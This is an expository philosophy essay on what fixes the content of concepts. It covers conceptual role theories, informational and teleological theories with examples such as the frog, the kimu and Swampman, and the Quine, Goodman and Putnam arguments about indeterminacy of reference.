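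Other concepts are also connected to the senses and to action. Gilbert Harman, in a paper excerpted in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, thinks that colour concepts get their content mainly from perception but partly from inference. Someone who sees that a patch is red infers that it is not also green, and she may take greenness in a fruit as a sign that it is unripe. The concept BECAUSE may get its content almost entirely from inference.

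Roles overlap, so changing one link can affect several concepts. Suppose the child on the ferry is now a little older. She believes that whales are fish, that fish have gills, and that animals with gills can breathe underwater. She hears two adults arguing about whether whales are fish and becomes unsure. She drops the link from WHALE to FISH and keeps the others.

| Concept | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
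| WHALE | "That is a whale" leads her to think that it is a fish, has gills and can breathe underwater | It leads to none of these thoughts |
| FISH | "There are no fish in this bay" leads her to think that there are no whales in it | It leaves the question open |
| GILLS | "That animal has no gills" leads her to think that it is not a whale | It leaves the question open |
| BREATHES UNDERWATER | "That animal can't breathe underwater" leads her to think that it is not a whale | It leaves the question open |

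She has learned nothing about gills, but she now reasons differently with the concept GILLS. If a concept's content is its whole role, the content of all four concepts has changed.

### If every link counts

Fodor and Lepore argue in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* that a theorist who counts some of a concept's inferential connections as part of its content will find it hard to justify leaving out the rest. If she can't, she ends up with meaning holism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* defines as the view that changing the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the others.

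An exact version of conceptual role shows how demanding this is. Hartry Field proposed that two sentences A and B have the same role for a person if, for every other sentence C, she thinks A exactly as probable given C as she thinks B given C. A single difference in confidence is enough to make the roles differ. (Harman calculated that someone who reasoned in this way from thirty pieces of evidence would have to keep track of a billion conditional probabilities.)

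On this view, no two people would share a concept, since any two people differ in some of their beliefs. A child who thinks that fish never sleep could not really disagree with her brother, who thinks they do. Nor could she change her mind, since her old belief and her new one would be about different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that nobody could validly draw a new conclusion, because the new belief would give the words different meanings from the ones they had in the premises.

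The difficulty about slimy snakes also returns, since beliefs that fix a concept's content can hardly be false. Even without holism, a theorist has to separate the uses of a concept that fix its content from those that are mistakes. If someone mistakes a coyote for a dog, that should not make DOG true of coyotes. Block describes a harder case from Kripke, in which one person answers "5" to the sum 57 + 65 by mistake. Another gives the same answer correctly, because by "+" he means a function that matches addition everywhere else but yields 5 for these two numbers. Critics argue that both could have the same dispositions to correct themselves, so we could not always distinguish them by saying that only the first would correct himself later.

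Fodor and Lepore also argue that conceptual roles don't combine as meanings do. The meaning of "brown cow" depends only on the meanings of "brown" and "cow" and on how grammar joins them. But someone may believe that brown cows are dangerous while thinking that hardly any brown things or cows are dangerous. The inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is then part of the phrase's role but doesn't come from the role of either word. Block answers by putting the inference into the roles of the words, so that part of the role of "brown" is to lead to "dangerous if it is a cow". This works, but it makes each word's role depend on everything the speaker believes, so two people are even less likely to share one.

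### Counting only some links

A more moderate theorist can say that only a few links fix a concept's content. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, having the concept VIXEN means being prepared to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal. Two people can share this concept even if only one of them thinks vixens are cunning.

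The traditional way to choose which links fix a concept's content is to count only analytic inferences, which are valid because of meaning alone. W. V. Quine criticized this idea in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that attempts to define "analytic" relied on notions that were no clearer, such as sameness of meaning. He also argued that we test our beliefs against experience as a group, so we can give up any of them if doing so improves our overall view. Anne, who thinks "whales are fish" is true by definition, might change her mind when she learns that whales have lungs. It would then be hard to say whether she had changed the meaning of a word or corrected a belief about whales.

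There may also be too few analytic inferences to distinguish some concepts. Block notes in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986) that "cat" and "dog" seem to support the same ones, such as the inference to "animal". Purring would distinguish cats, but it isn't part of the definition. Adding that "cat" implies "not a dog" uses the words themselves to tell the two meanings apart, so it can't show that two speakers mean the same thing by "cat".

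Some theorists look for a different test of what fixes content. According to Block, Christopher Peacocke appeals to the inferences that a thinker finds compelling without further reasons, while Paul Horwich appeals to the regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* appeals instead to the models psychologists use to explain how people classify and reason about things. A model for cats contains only a limited amount of information, for example that hunger causes scratching and happiness causes purring. Only the links in that model would fix the concept's content, not everything else someone knows about cats. This gives a principled reason to stop short of holism, but it doesn't ensure that two people's models contain the same links.

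### Similar enough

Perhaps people don't need to share exactly the same concept. Block suggests replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, much as probability theories replace believing and not believing with degrees of belief. The child and her brother could then discuss fish because their concepts are very similar.

If holism is true, it is hard to say what makes the two children's concepts of fish similar. The children wouldn't mean exactly the same thing by "swim", "fins" or "water" either, so they wouldn't strictly share the beliefs that fish swim, have fins and live in water, which would otherwise be the natural explanation.

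The philosopher Paul Churchland answered that a concept is a position or region in a space with many dimensions. In one of his examples, each dimension measures a feature of faces, such as nose width, and people find faces similar if they are close together in the space. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that such distances compare two people's concepts only if their spaces have the same dimensions. If you place Nebraska partly by its distance from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara, the geometry doesn't determine how much this matters to whether our concepts of Nebraska are similar, which leaves the old question of which beliefs count.

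They also ask what gives the dimensions their content. If a dimension represents redness because red things cause changes along it, they see no reason why DOG should not get its content from dogs in the same direct way. A concept's position in the space would then not be needed to explain its content.

Churchland responded with a mathematical measure, developed by Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell, that compares neural networks of different sizes by the pattern of distances among their states. Fodor and Lepore object that the dimensions of these networks are neurons, not features such as redness, so the measure shows at most that two brains are in similar states. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* also concludes that Churchland can't use the measure to answer them. The measure does show that two systems can be compared without shared dimensions, but Churchland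 still needs a reason to think that systems with similar patterns have thoughts about similar things.

Even a good measure of similarity might not do everything that sameness does. If Marilyn wants a diamond and believes that a shop sells diamonds, we expect her to go there, because her desire and her belief are about the same thing. If she believes only that it sells stones very similar to diamonds, we don't. But this example compares two thoughts in one mind, and similarity may be enough for comparing Marilyn with other people.

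### What internal duplicates share

Block also defends a two-factor theory. A concept's internal factor is its role in reasoning, which includes only what happens inside the thinker, and its external factor is what it refers to. On this theory, people whose concepts have different internal factors can still disagree. Joanna and Katy, who differ over whether snakes are slimy, contradict each other because both refer to snakes. Reference also lets the similarity reply avoid circularity, since we can match people's beliefs by their truth conditions before asking how similar their internal roles are.

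The internal factor is a kind of narrow content, and Block thinks psychology needs it to explain why duplicates behave alike. Suppose Block's trousers catch fire beside a swimming pool, and the same thing happens to his double on Twin Earth. Each thinks "Water, thank God, puts out fires" and jumps in. Their thoughts are about different liquids, but it would be odd to give two unrelated explanations of why they jumped.

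He adds a statistical version, in which a tour bus carries equal numbers of people from Earth and Twin Earth whose genes and histories of sensory stimulation don't differ in any relevant way. If psychologists classify beliefs by what they refer to, only half the passengers want water, and the psychologists have to attribute this variation to something that has made no difference to anyone's body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that externalists such as Burge and Robert Wilson agree that local causes matter but still see good reason to classify thoughts by the things they relate to. Psychologists could use both classifications, but only the narrow one captures what the passengers have in common.

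Truth conditions can also be too coarse to explain what one person does. If Ned Block believes "I am in danger of being run over", he will jump aside. If he believes "Ned Block is in danger of being run over" but has forgotten who he is, he may stay where he is, although the two beliefs are true in the same circumstances. This shows that psychology needs a notion of content finer than truth conditions. The further conclusion that this content should be narrow depends on the case of the duplicates.

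Harman thinks one factor is enough, because his conceptual roles extend to the things a thinker perceives and handles. Block doubts that this really differs from a two-factor theory. Suppose a traveller from Earth lands in a sea on Twin Earth and radios home "Surrounded by water". Perception then connects his concept with XYZ, which would seem to make his message true. Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false, so he must say that the concept's role involves the liquid the traveller normally uses it for. To explain how Putnam can refer to elms, Harman also includes the role that "elm" has in the minds of experts. Block thinks these additions amount to a theory of reference.

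Splitting content into two factors raises the question of how they are connected. Fodor and Lepore ask why a thought could not have the internal role of "water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block replies that anyone who believes thoughts have both inferential roles and truth conditions has to answer this. His partial answer is that the internal factor determines what a concept would refer to in each context, just as the shared meaning of "I" determines who it refers to when each speaker uses it.

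### The two-dimensional account

David Chalmers and Frank Jackson turned this idea into a general theory, two-dimensional semantics, which Chalmers applied to thoughts in *The Components of Content* (2002). The theory distinguishes considering a possibility as actual from considering it as counterfactual. If we suppose that our own lakes have contained XYZ all along, we are considering the XYZ world as actual, and water is XYZ. Now suppose that our lakes contain H2O, and we imagine how things would have been if they had contained XYZ. This treats the XYZ world as counterfactual, and if Putnam is right, the liquid in those lakes would not have been water.

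The table shows what "water" picks out in each combination, and whether the sentence "The lakes are full of water" is true.

| World taken as actual | Describing a world with H2O in its lakes | Describing a world with XYZ in its lakes |
|---|---|---|
| **H2O in the lakes** | H2O; true | H2O; false |
| **XYZ in the lakes** | XYZ; false | XYZ; true |

The whole table depends only on what is inside the thinker. Oscar and his twin would reach the same verdicts if they learned the same things about their surroundings, so they have the same table. The environment determines which row applies. Oscar's thoughts have the truth conditions in the top row, and his twin's have those in the bottom row. Chalmers identifies their shared narrow content with the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the world taken as actual is also the one described. (In Putnam's story both planets are in the same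 universe, so Chalmers marks a person and a time in each world to show whose lakes are in question.)

Some participants in a study by Tobia, Newman and Knobe said that XYZ is water in one sense. The theory can represent this sense with another table, in which "water" refers to whatever fills the lakes of the world being described. The sentence is then true in all four cells, so the two rows are identical and the thinker's environment makes no difference to its truth conditions.

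The account leaves room for error, because the table records what a thinker would conclude with full information and careful reasoning. The child may take a plastic bag for a fish, but she would change her mind if she examined it. People whose concepts have different narrow contents can also disagree. A chemist may identify water by its composition and a child by its taste, but if both concepts pick out H2O in their shared surroundings, they can disagree about whether a glass contains water. If one of them uses "water" in the sense that covers XYZ, they may agree on all the facts about a glass of XYZ and differ only about what to call it.

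Critics object that people don't have the dispositions that would fill in such a table. Nobody could take in a complete description of a world, and someone's verdict might depend on the order in which she learned the facts. In *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, Schroeter and Schroeter doubt more generally that people who share a concept have matching dispositions. Someone could reject almost any assumption about Emmanuel Macron, even that he is a human being, and still be talking about the same man as everyone else. Schroeter and Schroeter think two thoughts involve the same concept because memory and communication link them, as when a listener automatically adds what she hears about Macron to what she already believes about him.

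Chalmers and Jackson reply in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001) that having a concept requires only a conditional ability to work out what it applies to, given enough information about a case and enough reasoning. The thinker need not have a definition or have considered the case before. Jackson also points out that Kripke and Putnam relied on this ability when they described unfamiliar cases and expected readers to reach a verdict. Someone who doubts that Macron is human could still work out whom she had been talking about if she learned the relevant facts, including how she picked up his name.

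This deals with the complaint that nobody can survey a whole world, but it deals less well with Kripke's worry about mistakes. A person's actual dispositions include dispositions to reason badly, so only the verdicts she would reach by reasoning well can count. It is hard to say which verdicts those are without already assuming what her concept applies to. Chalmers defines the narrow content of a thought by what it would be rational to conclude and does not try to reduce it to dispositions, so the table describes what internal duplicates might share but does not explain what gives them that content.

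### Words as instructions

Chomsky defends a more radical internalism in *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind* (2000), where he denies that words themselves refer to things. People use words to refer to things, in ways that depend on their interests and circumstances. If London burned down and its people rebuilt it somewhere else with different materials, it might still be London. Someone can also call London both polluted and badly run, although air can be polluted but can't be badly run. Chomsky doubts that any object in the world matches everything we say about London.

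He makes the same point about water. A cup of tap water becomes a cup of tea when someone dips a tea bag in it. But if the water company has put tea in the reservoir as a purifier, what comes out of the tap is water, even if a chemist could not tell it from the tea. If "water" has no extension apart from what people use it for on particular occasions, then the Twin Earth argument fails at its second premise, that Oscar's word and his twin's have different extensions.

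In *Conjoining Meanings* (2018), the philosopher Paul Pietroski proposes that the meaning of a word is an instruction to the mind to fetch a concept, and that grammar supplies instructions for combining concepts. The same word can give access to several related concepts. For example, "book" fetches a concept of a physical object when someone says that a book weighs a pound, and a concept of a text when someone says that they have translated it.

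This approach explains things speakers know about their language that have nothing to do with their surroundings. English speakers know that "John is eager to please" is about John pleasing others and that "John is easy to please" is about others pleasing John. A theory of how the mind combines concepts can explain this difference, and learning more about John would not help.

Opponents can accept the examples and say that a flexible word still refers to something each time someone uses it. They can also point to Jason Stanley's argument, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that theories which tie "dog" to the set of dogs have been noticeably more productive than those which tie it to inferences or other features of its use. Pietroski's theory is not inferential, but it also has to account for what linguists have explained using truth and reference.

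On the instruction view, a sentence such as "whales are fish" is not true or false by itself. A speaker makes a mistake when the claim she uses it to make on some occasion is wrong. In *Maurice v. Judd*, the whalemen and the naturalist could have shared the word "fish", with access through it to both a seafarer's concept and an anatomist's. They could then agree about the whale's lungs and still disagree about which concept the inspection law required. But an instruction to fetch the anatomist's concept does not explain why that concept is true of sharks and not of whales. Chomsky doubts that even mental symbols stand for things in the world. Pietroski leaves room for concepts that are true of things, but his theory of word meaning would then need an additional account of what makes them true of those things.

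## Content fixed by what a learned state carries information about or was selected for

Informational semantics is one account of what makes concepts true of things in the world. It holds that a mental state is about horses because horses reliably cause it, much as the rings in a tree stump indicate the tree's age. This explanation uses only causes and regularities, so it could show how thoughts come to be about anything at all.

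This view also avoids holism. *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* points out that, on this view, WATCH could play an almost arbitrarily bizarre role in someone's reasoning and still be the same concept. Two people with very different beliefs about horses can therefore share HORSE. But not every concept can work like this, since some things, such as the addition function, don't cause anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that defenders therefore usually claim the theory covers only some concepts, and may leave the rest to conceptual role.

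### Cows on dark nights

If a stump's rings really indicate that the tree lived for twelve years, then it did live for twelve years. A thought, by contrast, can be false, and the plain informational view has trouble explaining how. Suppose a learner has a mental state that we would like to call HORSE, with this (invented) history:

| What the learner meets | Encounters | Times the state occurs |
|---|---|---|
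| Horses | 100 | 90 |
| Cows in daylight | 390 | 0 |
| Cows on dark nights | 10 | 8 |
| Everything else | 10,000 | 2 |

The state occurs 100 times, 90 of them with a horse present, so the probability of a horse given the state is 0.90. The probability of a horse or a cow on a dark night, given the state, is 0.98. If the state means whatever it indicates most reliably, it means horse-or-cow-on-a-dark-night rather than horse. If its content also includes the last two causes, the probability rises to 1 and the state is never false. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory produces contents joined by "or".

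We could instead ask how often each thing causes the state when the learner meets it. This favours horses, which cause it 90% of the time, over cows, which cause it only 2% of the time. Robert Rupert proposed a theory like this in 1999. But cows on dark nights cause the state 80% of the time, and if they had fooled the learner on all ten occasions, their rate would have been higher than that of horses. Rupert therefore counts only natural kinds, which excludes cows on dark nights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a harder case for him. A child may think of pigs more reliably when someone asks "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than when she sees a pig. If such questions count as a kind, her concept PIG would be about the question.

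### Training and dependence

Fred Dretske's first solution, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), was to count only what causes the state while a teacher is training the learner. The teacher makes sure that only horses produce it. The state then means horse, and if a cow produces it later, the learner has made a mistake.

Fodor objected that learning has no clear stopping point, and he thought that having one wouldn't help. If the learner had met a cow on a dark night during training, the cow would have produced the state too, so the training fits horse-or-cow-on-a-dark-night as well as it fits horse. The teacher meant the learner to pick out horses, but the theory was supposed to explain content without relying on anyone's intentions.

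Dretske later appealed to the reason a state acquires its role in behaviour. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) illustrates this version with an animal that learns to reach to the right when a light comes on, because the light has indicated a peanut on that side. The peanuts explain why the animal's inner response to the light came to control its reaching. That response therefore has the function of indicating a peanut, and it is wrong if the light comes on and there is no peanut. This partly answers Fodor, since a cow the learner never met cannot explain why training gave the state its role.

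One weakness is Dretske's strict definition of indication. A state indicates something only if, in the relevant conditions, the state never occurs without that thing. In his example, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor if only people ring doorbells, but not if people start making the bells out of nuts and squirrels ring them. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports Fodor's doubt that learners often meet this standard throughout training and start making mistakes only afterward.

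Fodor's own solution compares what would happen if different causal links broke. If horses stopped causing the state, cows on dark nights would stop causing it too, because they do so only when the learner takes them for horses. But if the learner bought a torch and cows stopped causing the state, horses would still cause it. On this theory of asymmetric dependence, a state means horse if:

- it is a law that horses cause the state;
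- whenever something else causes it, that link depends on the link with horses, and not the other way round;
- the dependence holds at the present time and is not just a matter of history.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food already did, but its salivating is not a thought about food.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that an electrode in the right place could produce almost any brain state, whether or not horses also produce it, so the second condition would hardly ever hold. Fodor restricts his laws to an "intact" thinker, which may exclude people with electrodes in their brains. But an intact thinker is presumably one whose perception and reasoning work properly, and saying what counts as working properly seems to require an account of what perception and reasoning are for.

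Critics also ask why the link with cows should depend on the link with horses. The obvious explanation is that the state already means horse and the learner mistakes cows for horses. A defender can reply that the three conditions mention only causes and laws, regardless of why the conditions hold. That reply avoids circularity in the definition, but the pattern that is supposed to produce content still looks like a result of content.

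### What the frog sees

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because only pumping explains why natural selection preserved hearts. A heart that can no longer pump still has this function. Teleosemantics explains content in terms of such functions, so a mental state can be wrong in roughly the way a heart can fail to pump.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains the main disagreement with the example of a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Fodor supposes that the flies in the frog's pond are all small, dark and moving, and that nothing else there is. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful to the frog's ancestors as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so natural selection does not seem to determine which of the two the frog's visual state is about.

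Ruth Millikan looks at the mechanism that uses the state, which for the frog is the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. Its function is to feed the frog, and it did so in the past because food was there when the state occurred. So the state means "frog food here". By the same reasoning, a beaver's tail slap means danger, because diving for cover benefits other beavers only when danger is nearby. The slap can mean this despite many false alarms, as long as it has matched real danger often enough to be useful.

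Karen Neander objected that the frog's past meals depended on more than the presence of food. The fly also had to be free of disease, for example, and there couldn't be a crow standing nearby. Millikan's theory therefore seems to make the frog's state mean something like "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan replied that nothing reaching the frog's eyes carries such detailed information, so its visual system cannot have the function of producing states that match that information.

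Neander's own theory starts with what the frog's visual system responds to, which is size, darkness and movement but not nutritional value. Natural selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had, so on this theory the state means that something small, dark and moving is here. Frogs can still make mistakes, as when one with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

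Manolo Martínez thinks that the state is about the natural kind that explains why these features and food value tend to occur together, which is roughly flies. The three theories differ about when the frog is wrong:

| What the state means | Snapping at a drifting speck of soot | Snapping at an edible beetle |
|---|---|---|
| Frog food (Millikan) | Wrong | Right |
| Something small, dark and moving (Neander) | Right | Right |
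| A fly (Martínez) | Wrong | Wrong |

Pietroski invented colour-blind creatures called kimu to show what is strange about Millikan's answer. A mutation gives them an inner state that red things produce. They enjoy being in it, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here, and it has nothing to do with red. Yet a kimu would run towards a red flag in a crowd of snorf, and might not recognise a snorf in front of it.

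Millikan accepts this result. She asks how a tortoise could otherwise think of something as food, since it cannot see whether something is nutritious. Neander's theory implies that the kimu see red, which fits their behaviour better. But Neander offers it only for perception, and it could not cover all concepts because, as Millikan points out, thoughts about tomorrow are never caused by tomorrow.

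### The problem of distance

In the invented example, a horse was present on 90 of the 100 occasions when the state occurred. A horse-like pattern of light on the learner's retina may well have been present on all 100. The state would then indicate the retinal image more reliably than it indicates horses. But someone who sees a horse and wants to ride it walks across the field, which she would not do if she were thinking about her own retina. A theory might solve the problem of the cows and still fail to explain why the state represents horses rather than retinal images. Roche and Sober argue in *Disjunction and Distality* that a theory has to solve both problems, and they test whether eight basic probabilistic theories and 240 hybrids do so.

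Fodor's theory has difficulty explaining why a state means horses rather than something closer in the causal chain, such as a retinal image. Suppose that horses cause the state only by producing one particular image. If that image stopped causing the state, horses would too, but if horses came to look different, the old image would still cause it. The link with horses therefore depends on the link with the image, so the theory implies that the state means the image. Real horses produce many different images and sounds, so there may be no single link on which all the others depend, in which case the theory implies that the state has no content.

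Dretske found the same difficulty in ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide them down towards sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. The magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but they are working perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

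Dretske responded that a state has a definite distant content only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. If it can, there is no fixed list of nearer causes that the state could be about instead. Barry Loewer pointed out that a creature stops learning when it dies, so the list is eventually complete.

Neander argues that natural selection favoured responses to retinal images because they were a means of responding to objects, and not the reverse, so the state is about the objects. Millikan's solution relies on the fact that retinal images don't feed frogs. Neither solution has ended the debate. Peter Schulte thinks that Neander's theory goes wrong for some senses, such as smell, and has revised it to give a central place to perceptual constancies, such as seeing a shirt as the same colour in different light. A forthcoming paper by Lance Balthazar, listed on PhilArchive,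 uses colour constancy to challenge the revised version.

### Succeeding at a task

Natural selection may have shaped the frog's response to flies, but it did not give anyone a concept of skyscrapers. Fodor pressed this point, although he argued that most simple concepts are innate. Learned states may get their functions from the evolved mechanisms that produce them, but Shea replies that the functions of these mechanisms are often too general to determine what a learned state is about. Someone who keeps hearing a loon's song may learn its pattern, but the general function of finding patterns doesn't determine whether the new state is about loons, one particular loon or a sequence of sounds.

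His own account begins with tasks. Producing an outcome is a system's task if the system can produce it in varied conditions and natural selection, learning from feedback or the organism's own survival has stabilised its tendency to do so. Deliberate design can also give a system a task, and training objectives might do something similar for language models. An internal state has its content because its relation to something in the environment, such as a correlation, explains how the system succeeds at the task.

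Shea illustrates this with a toy robot that moves along a line and recharges its battery at one point. One internal quantity, *t*, corresponds to the charger's location. Another, *r*, varies with the robot's own position. The robot calculates δ = *t* − *r* and moves until δ is zero. If the charger is at 10 and the robot is at 4, δ is 6, so the robot moves six units and recharges. Recharging has kept the robot going in the past, so reaching the charger is its task. Since the correlation between *r* and position explains how the robot gets there, *r* represents position. If interference adds 3 to *r*, δ reaches zero when the robot is at 7, and it stops short because it has misrepresented where it is.

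In a reply to his critics, Shea reports Frances Egan's objection that contents of this kind add nothing to an explanation. An engineer could describe the robot's movements in terms of only its circuits and wheels, but that description would miss the fact that its journeys from different starting points all end at the charger.

The account does not yet extend to concepts like HORSE. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, thinks philosophers need to understand better how conceptual thought works before they offer a theory of such concepts' content. He adds that the connection between content and consciousness makes concepts harder to explain than the unconscious states he discussed earlier.

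### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that particles collide by chance in a swamp and form an exact physical duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, behaves just as Davidson does, but he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. If functions come from history, his brain states have no functions, so standard teleosemantics implies that he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions. Most people find this hard to accept. The theory also has difficulty with consciousness. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a mental state with content.

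Millikan and Neander think the intuition is mistaken. People in 1700 could easily have imagined water that wasn't H2O, but if Putnam is right, they would have been imagining something impossible. Thoughts may likewise have a hidden nature that consists in their history. David Papineau argues instead that teleosemantics tells us only what thoughts are in the actual world, so a merely possible exception doesn't matter. Schulte objects that even a possible exception conflicts with the claim that having content is nothing more than having the right history.

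Shea accepts part of the result and tries to make it more plausible. He imagines two monkeys that have just formed by chance in a swamp. When they see a grape, one reaches for it and the other reaches 15 degrees to its right. At first, he argues, nothing makes one movement a success and the other a failure. Then the first monkey eats some grapes, which helps keep it alive and reinforces its way of reaching. It now has a task at which it can fail, and its inner states begin to have content. On this view, a duplicate acquires content soon after it starts interacting with its surroundings. Swampman seems to have opinions about philosophy from the start, so the view is much harder to accept for him than for the monkeys.

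### Same model, different training

These theories give a new reason why two learners with the same internal model could have different concepts. Suppose one trainer rewards a dog for finding truffles, and another rewards a dog for finding a mould that gives off the same odour. Both dogs learn to respond to the odour, end up exactly alike inside, and now work in the same wood. On Dretske's later theory, if both respond to a truffle, the first dog is right and the second is wrong, because they were trained to find different things. A theory like Neander's might avoid this difference, since both dogs' states could be about the odour their noses respond to.

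In Millikan's theory, a creature's categories also depend on its needs. Frog food includes flies and beetles because frogs can live on them, and an animal with a different digestion would need a different category. Whether something is frog food is still a fact about the world, and a frog can be wrong about it. Such content depends on things outside the creature's head but doesn't require a universal ontology. Rupert and Martínez rely more on the world's own divisions, because each uses natural kinds to exclude unwanted contents. Their solutions work only if some groupings are natural kinds and others, such as the group containing all horses plus any cow on a dark night, are not.

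## Whether the world supplies one correct set of categories

Rupert's and Martínez's theories may need nature to favour some groupings over others. Theories based on usage or on a thinker's internal model may need this too, because everything people say, and every connection among their beliefs, seems to fit many different assignments of reference.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Quine imagines a linguist who has to translate an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in various situations. To understand the answers, he first has to find out which sounds express agreement, perhaps by repeating the speaker's own remarks and noting how the speaker responds. If the speaker agrees when a rabbit is in view and disagrees otherwise, the guess looks right.

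This evidence shows when people accept "Gavagai" as a one-word sentence, but not what the word "gavagai" is true of. It could be true of whole rabbits, brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or rabbit parts that are still attached. It might even name the single scattered object that all rabbits make up, or the property of being a rabbit. Wherever one of these is present, the others are too, so pointing at one also points at the rest.

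The linguist might point to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. The answer "yes" favours whole rabbits only if the linguist has already translated one of the speaker's words as "same". If that word instead means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker who is talking about rabbit parts would also answer "yes". Quine thinks that we can always make up for a strange translation of one word by adjusting others. He likewise concludes that two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say, yet translate the same whole sentence in ways that are not even roughly equivalent.

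Quine allows only evidence about how people respond to stimulation, so a causal theorist may want to add the speaker's causal contact with rabbits. But this raises the qua problem again, because anyone in causal contact with a rabbit is also in contact with its parts and its present stage.

### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) raises a similar difficulty about learning from experience. Goodman defined a new word, "grue", and it has a natural partner, "bleen". For some future time *t*:

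- something is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue;
- something is bleen if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or nobody examines it before *t* and it is green.

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If these past cases support the prediction that the next emeralds will be green, they seem to support equally the prediction that the next ones will be grue. But an emerald first examined after *t* is grue only if it is blue, so the two predictions conflict.

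The form of their definitions does not show whether "grue" and "bleen" or "green" and "blue" are the artificial words. Our definition of "grue" mentions a time, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would also have to mention a time to define "green." For her, something is green if it is grue and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is bleen and nobody does. Each pair of words can be defined from the other in exactly the same way.

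Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it successfully in many past predictions. On this view, the difference depends on the history of a community's language. A community that had always predicted with "grue" would have had just as good a record until *t*. Anyone who thinks this community would be making a mistake has to say what is wrong with its categories other than that they are unfamiliar to us.

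### Three sprinters, shuffled

Putnam's permutation argument applies to a whole language at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* illustrates it with three sprinters, Usain Bolt, Justin Gatlin and Asafa Powell, and the predicate "is Jamaican", which is true of Bolt and Powell. To include a relation as well, suppose that in one race Bolt came first, Powell second and Gatlin third. Now replace Bolt with Gatlin, Gatlin with Powell, and Powell with Bolt in the reference of every word:

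| Word | Ordinary reference | Shuffled reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Bolt" | Bolt | Gatlin |
| "Gatlin" | Gatlin | Powell |
| "Powell" | Powell | Bolt |
| "is Jamaican" | Bolt and Powell | Gatlin and Bolt |
| "beat" (winner first) | Bolt–Powell, Powell–Gatlin, Bolt–Gatlin | Gatlin–Bolt, Bolt–Powell, Gatlin–Powell |

Every word now refers to something different, but every sentence keeps its truth value. "Bolt is Jamaican" is still true, because "Bolt" refers to Gatlin and "is Jamaican" is now true of him. "Gatlin is Jamaican" is still false, because "Gatlin" refers to Powell, who is not in the new extension of "is Jamaican". "Powell beat Gatlin" is still true, because the pair Bolt–Powell is in the new extension of "beat". "Every Jamaican beat Gatlin" is still true, because Gatlin and Bolt both stand in the new relation to Powell.

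The same holds for any sentence in this language. A predicate is true of a man on the ordinary reading exactly when its shuffled counterpart is true of his replacement, so simple sentences keep their truth values. So do sentences built from them with "not", "and" and "or", because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. Sentences with "everyone" and "someone" also keep their truth values, because each sprinter replaces exactly one sprinter, so the replacements include all three men.

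It might seem that the shuffled reading would fail if the race had gone differently. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam shows how to preserve truth in every possible situation by letting the reference of the words vary with the situation. His example reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" using the invented words "cat\*" and "mat\*":

| Situation | "Cat\*" is true of | "Mat\*" is true of | "A cat\* is on a mat\*" |
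|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | Cherries | Trees | True |
| A cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | Cats | Mats | True |
| No cat is on a mat | Cherries | Quarks | False |

The new sentence is true in exactly the situations where a cat is on a mat. So if only the truth conditions of whole sentences fix the reference of words, nothing makes our word "cat" refer to cats rather than cats\*.

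According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam took the absurd result that we might be talking about cherries as a reason to reject metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is as it is independently of our theories. On that view, even a theory that passes every test could be false. But if our words refer to whatever makes our total theory true, almost any consistent theory is true, because almost any world contains enough things for the theory's terms to refer to.

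### A score for interpretations

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replies that most groupings of things are too miscellaneous for words to refer to them easily. He adapts a suggestion that G. H. Merrill made to realists, though Merrill was not one himself. On this view, natural properties mark real similarities among things, and an interpretation is better the more natural the properties it assigns to words. Lewis expected physics to discover the most natural properties, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer the definition they need in terms of these. Lewis ranks the class of silver things as more natural than the class of metal things, followed by green things and then grue things.

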